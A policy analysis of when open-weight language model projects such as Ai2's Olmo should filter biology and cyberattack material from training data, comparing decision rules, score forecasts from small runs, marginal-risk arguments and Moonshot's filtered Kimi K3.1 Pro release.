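A project could instead use a test of hazardous knowledge and filter if it expects the model to reach, say, 50% on the robust subset. This is the only easy-to-apply rule that measures what filtering removes. The unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored 43% and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model scored 58%, so 50% falls between the scores from a weak training recipe and a good one. The rule covers only biology and requires a forecast of the model's score. A high score is also poor evidence that a model could help anyone do harm,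 so some harmless projects would filter under this rule.

Waiting for near-expert results on harder tests avoids that problem. The cut-off could be the score of expert virologists on the text-only Virology Capabilities Test, about 22%. A model that reaches it can solve some of the practical problems that stop beginners. But small trial runs would probably score close to zero on such a test, so the project couldn't use them to predict whether the full-sized model would reach the cut-off. It would find out only after training that model, and could then filter the training data only for the next one.

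A distance rule would require filtering only when a model comes within, say, 5 WMDP points of the best unfiltered open-weight model. The reasoning is that someone choosing among free models would pick the stronger one. But the reference point sometimes moves quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from a simulated 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks as of June 2026, completed 11 steps on average, and Kimi K3, released in July, completed 17. A project that stayed a fixed distance behind could have become much more capable within weeks without having to filter.

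The last rule is to filter from the start, whatever the model's size, because a released model can't be recalled. This rule doesn't require forecasting when a model will become hazardous, and filtering adds around 2% to the compute of a large run. Ai2 already has much of the machinery. To protect privacy, Ettinger and colleagues ran two Gemma language models over a collection of about 156 million academic PDFs and removed 4.9% of them. A hazard classifier could run at the same point in the pipeline.

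The case against filtering everything is stronger for some projects than for others. Pythia's developers wanted an ordinary baseline for research, and filtering would have made it less ordinary while removing almost nothing dangerous. Filtering also reduces a model's biomedical knowledge. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. The same methods can remove historical events or viewpoints, and filtering a public dataset affects other models whose developers may not know about it. Fully open projects can partly address this by publishing their filtering rules, but they can't control who copies the method.

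Filtering can also make a project overconfident. AISI (2026), in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, although further training can undo it. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

### The rules applied to four models

The table shows whether each rule would have told the project to filter. Compute, where known, is in FLOP.

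| Rule and illustrative cut-off | When the project has the answer | Pythia 12B (2023) | OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | SmolLM3 (July 2025) | Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 billion parameters | Before training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Before training | No (2 × 10²²) | Yes (1.3 × 10²⁴) | No (2 × 10²³) | Yes (1.1 × 10²⁴) |
| 50% on the robust subset | After training, or by forecast | Probably not | Very likely | Too close to call | Very likely |
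| Level with expert virologists | After training | Almost certainly not | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Within 5 WMDP points of the best unfiltered open-weight model | After training, or by forecast | Almost certainly not | No (9.8 behind) | Almost certainly not | No (8.7 behind) |
| Always filter | Before training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody seems to have published robust-subset or virology scores for these four models, so those two rows are inferences. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 58% on the robust subset, and the 32-billion version should do better. SmolLM3 might score near Gemma 3 4B's 52%. The "possible" rating for Olmo 3 is based on Meta's coding model, which has the same number of parameters and scored 23.8% on the virology test.

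The distance row compares each OLMo model with the strongest Qwen model of the same size available at the time. Comparing OLMo with the larger open-weight models of the time would probably widen the gap. The comparison with Qwen assumes that Alibaba didn't filter Qwen's training data, which outsiders can't check.

The parameter rule does badly because it catches Pythia-12B, the weakest of the four on general tests, and misses SmolLM3, which had nine times the training compute. The compute rule does better here, but partly because its cut-off suits these models. A cut-off of 10²³ FLOP would also catch SmolLM3, and the EU's 10²⁵ would catch none of the four.

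Within the OLMo family, the robust-subset rule would first have applied to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in 2024, the parameter rule to the 13-billion version the same year, and the compute rule to the 32-billion version in March 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the robust subset until August 2025, so of these four projects only Olmo 3 could have used it before training.

### Forecasting from small runs

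Ai2 already makes its data decisions on small models before training larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Walsh and colleagues worked out most of the OLMo 2 recipe at 1 billion parameters and found that it carried over well to 7, 13 and 32 billion.

Small models are hard to grade, however. Walsh and colleagues' smallest model barely beat guessing on multiple-choice tests after pretraining, so a low WMDP score from a run that size would say nothing about a larger one. Ettinger and colleagues got around this by measuring how surprised the model is by the correct answer:

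bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If the answer is 20 bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits / 20 bytes = 0.5, and one that gives it 1 in 64 scores 6 bits / 20 bytes = 0.3. Lower is better. The second model has learned more, though it may still choose the wrong option on a test. Ettinger and colleagues checked the measure on 25 small OLMo 2 models and 70 open-weight ones, and found that it picked up differences at the scale of their experiments. The largest experiment used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.05% of the full 32-billion-parameter run.

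A project could add hazardous-knowledge questions to the swarm of 30-million-parameter models that Ettinger and colleagues used to choose Olmo 3's data mix. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens, with about five models for every category of text. Documents flagged by a hazard filter could be one more category, and the WMDP biology questions one more test. With 25 categories, that means 125 models and a total of

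125 × 6 × 30 million × 3 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is under 0.01% of the full run. The swarm would show how much the flagged documents help a model answer the questions. It wouldn't give the final score, and models this tiny may learn too little about rare subjects to show any effect, the same problem that led Rathi and Radford to test filtering on medicine instead.

A final score needs a larger trial model. OLMo 2 Instruct scored 48.4% on WMDP at 7 billion parameters and 57.4% at 32 billion. Assuming that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points, the gain per tenfold is

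(57.4 − 48.4) / log₁₀(32/7) ≈ 13.6 points

Olmo 3 Instruct scored 54.5% at 7 billion parameters, so the forecast at 32 billion is 54.5 + 9.0 = 63.5%. The actual score was 66.5%. The next table applies the same 13.6 points to the other families with two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Forecast for the larger | Actual | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 54.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | −3.0 |
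| Olmo 3 Think | 57.3 | 66.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 58.7 | 67.7 | 67.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off | 64.2 | 72.4 | 71.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, thinking on | 65.1 | 73.3 | 76.0 | −2.7 |
| Apertus | 51.5 | 64.3 | 55.8 | +8.5 |

Five of the six forecasts came within 3 points, which is about as close as a 734-question sample allows, so some of this accuracy is luck. The Apertus forecast was far too high, but that is the less harmful kind of mistake because it leads only to unnecessary filtering. A forecast that is too low can lead a project to leave hazardous text in, so a sensible project would add a margin of perhaps 5 points to its forecast. Suppose the cut-off were 65% on WMDP. Ai2 would not have filtered based on the plain forecast of 63.5% for Olmo 3 Instruct, and the real model would have exceeded the cut-off. With the margin, the forecast would have been 68.5%, and Ai2 would have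 filtered.

Forecasts from much smaller models need more care. Walsh and colleagues found that midtraining raised scores by 37% at 1 billion parameters but only 12% at 32 billion, so extrapolating from a midtrained 1-billion-parameter model would exaggerate the benefit of midtraining for larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) is a public collection of models in 14 sizes, trained on 25 data recipes with three random starts each. Researchers can use it to test how well small experiments predict larger ones, but its largest models have only about 1 billion parameters.

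A 7-billion-parameter trial takes about 214,000 chip-hours at the training speeds Ettinger and colleagues report, or roughly $430,000 at $2 an hour. Ai2 trains a model of that size anyway, so using it as a trial would mostly add delay. The names of the Olmo 3 base models include the dates October 2025 for the 7-billion version and November 2025 for the 32-billion one, so the larger run had probably started before the smaller model was ready to test. Developers can shorten the wait by taking a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, lowering the learning rate to finish it quickly, and testing the result. Ettinger and colleagues describe doing this to check progress, but call it too expensive at 32 billion.

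Both sizes of Olmo 3 also share the same pretraining mix. If the forecast for the larger model shows that filtering is needed, the project can train both on the filtered text.

### Are stronger public models a good enough excuse?

Many people would reply that none of this matters while much stronger open-weight models are free to download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for testing claims like this. An assessor identifies the threat, the risk and defences that already exist without open models, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions involved. They reviewed existing research and found too little evidence to measure the added risk for most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

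Without Olmo 3 32B, a novice who wants to misuse biology could still use the internet, closed chatbots and Qwen 3 32B, which scored 8.7 points higher than Olmo 3.1 Think on WMDP. In a laboratory trial, Active Site found no significant benefit even from the far stronger closed models of mid-2025. On this evidence, releasing Olmo 3 32B added very little risk, and the marginal-risk defence holds.

The framework was built for deciding whether to release a model, though, not whether to filter its training data. A project that filters still releases its weights, data and code, and keeps nearly all the benefits of openness. The useful comparison is therefore between two open releases, one trained with the hazardous text and one without. The marginal-risk defence shows that filtering has small benefits, but its drawbacks are small too.

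Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, treats releasing a model and filtering its data as separate decisions in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a severe pandemic. He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open models help outside researchers study how to control much more powerful AI, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He therefore wouldn't campaign for or against such releases. He does want their developers to at least filter out virology data, and guesses that filtering or unlearning might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

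Greenblatt's estimate of the damage, $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, can be used in the earlier rule that filtering is worthwhile if p × m × H > c. If we take the lower figure and assume filtering halves the risk, H is $50 billion. Suppose c is $1 million, which covers computing, staff time and some lost usefulness. Filtering is then worthwhile if p × m is above 1 in 50,000. A model with a 1% chance of giving material help, 1% of which people couldn't get elsewhere, has a p × m of 1 in 10,000, well above that threshold. Filtering probably wouldn't be worthwhile for Pythia-12B, since one in a million is a high estimate of p for a model that can't beat guessing on a general exam.

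The result depends heavily on H, which is a guess. Greenblatt counts about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his figure of 100,000 requires a larger increase or worse pandemics. If H were ten times smaller, the model in the example would also fail the test.

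A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that safety researchers mostly use models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the largest open ones. The commenter added that developers would lose less by filtering small models, because customers who need biology would choose a larger model anyway. This is a good argument for filtering SmolLM3 but a weaker one for filtering OLMo, which Ai2 builds partly for scientists.

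A weaker open model could also pose some marginal risk even when stronger models are public, because the stronger ones may need more expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it usable. Running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models when the paper was written, takes at least $200,000 worth of chips, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer, where nobody can monitor it. However, people can rent chips, and Qwen 3 32B needs the same hardware as Olmo 3 32B. Hardware would matter more if a small fully open model became the best of its size.

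### What happens if the leaders filter

The marginal-risk defence assumes that someone else keeps releasing strong unfiltered models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave a reason to doubt that when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Moonshot said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the model to become the strongest open-weight model in the world once they were public.

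*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, though the company had not set out to train that ability. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test, in which the model has three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. The filter thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3, as 33.3%. The filter took back only about a sixth of the improvement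 since then:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of their model's above-chance score in biology. That figure and Moonshot's come from very different tests, but Moonshot's filtering would be expected to have a smaller effect because hacking skill overlaps with programming skill and Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it retains whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining.

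Moonshot applies a form of the distance rule, with closed models as the reference. Maier reports that the company aims to stay behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule allowed its open model to go from 33% to 81% in about three months. The gap between open and closed models has also shrunk, from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven months, according to AISI estimates reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

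The marginal-risk defence still holds for now. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, above the filtered Kimi. Moonshot removed only cyberattack material, so the release doesn't change the comparison in biology. Leading developers can't lower the reference point by filtering, because people will still have copies of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3 32B.

Filtering by leading developers can stop the best unfiltered models from improving. Suppose every leading developer filtered its biology data from 2027. The best unfiltered models would then be those of 2026, and each new unfiltered Olmo would come closer to them and eventually pass them. The argument that stronger unfiltered models already exist, which was sound for Olmo 3, would then no longer hold. The argument is also circular if many projects use it, since each unfiltered release becomes the next project's reason not to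 filter. OpenAI had already filtered gpt-oss, so a project that relies on the argument should name the models it is comparing itself with, check whether their developers filtered the training data, and repeat the check for each release.

Laws could have the same effect as voluntary filtering. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. If regulators counted publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers, who release most of the strongest open-weight models, might all have to remove these abilities from their models.

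### Growing beyond 32 billion parameters

The Olmo family may not stay small. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that a new cluster of Nvidia chips was running. The cluster is part of Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure (OMAI), a $152 million project that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia fund. Iz Beltagy, a research lead on the Olmo team, listed "scaled pretraining" among its plans. Ai2 had not announced an Olmo language model above 32 billion parameters by November.

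The grant is large enough to pay for a run with ten times the compute of Olmo 3 32B. That model cost about $2.75 million in computing at market prices, so the larger run would cost about $27 million. It would use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. But the grant also has to pay for much besides final runs, and Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up as much as 82% of a training effort.

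Ai2's software points towards a different kind of growth. In October it released Olmo-core 3 for training large mixture-of-experts models, for which a parameter count and a compute estimate can give opposite answers. Imagine a model with 200 billion parameters that uses 20 billion at a time and trains on 6 trillion tokens. Its compute is

6 × 20 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

which is less than Olmo 3 32B used and below the illustrative line of 10²⁴. By parameter count, it is more than six times as large.

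Its WMDP score is also harder to forecast. Adding 13.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters to Olmo 3 Instruct's 66.5% gives a forecast of about 77% if knowledge depends on all 200 billion parameters, or about 64% if it depends on the 20 billion in use. The higher forecast would match Qwen 3 32B's score, and the lower one would fall below Olmo 3 Instruct's. Ai2 could find out which is closer by first training a few small mixture-of-experts models and measuring their bits per byte on the hazardous questions.

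Filtering would also have a greater downside for such a model, because the Olmo team has been talking to scientists so that its next models are useful to them, and biologists would notice missing papers. A precise classifier would therefore suit Ai2 better than a word list that removes every document it flags. Building and checking a classifier takes time, so Ai2 would need to start well before it fixes the data mix for its next large run.
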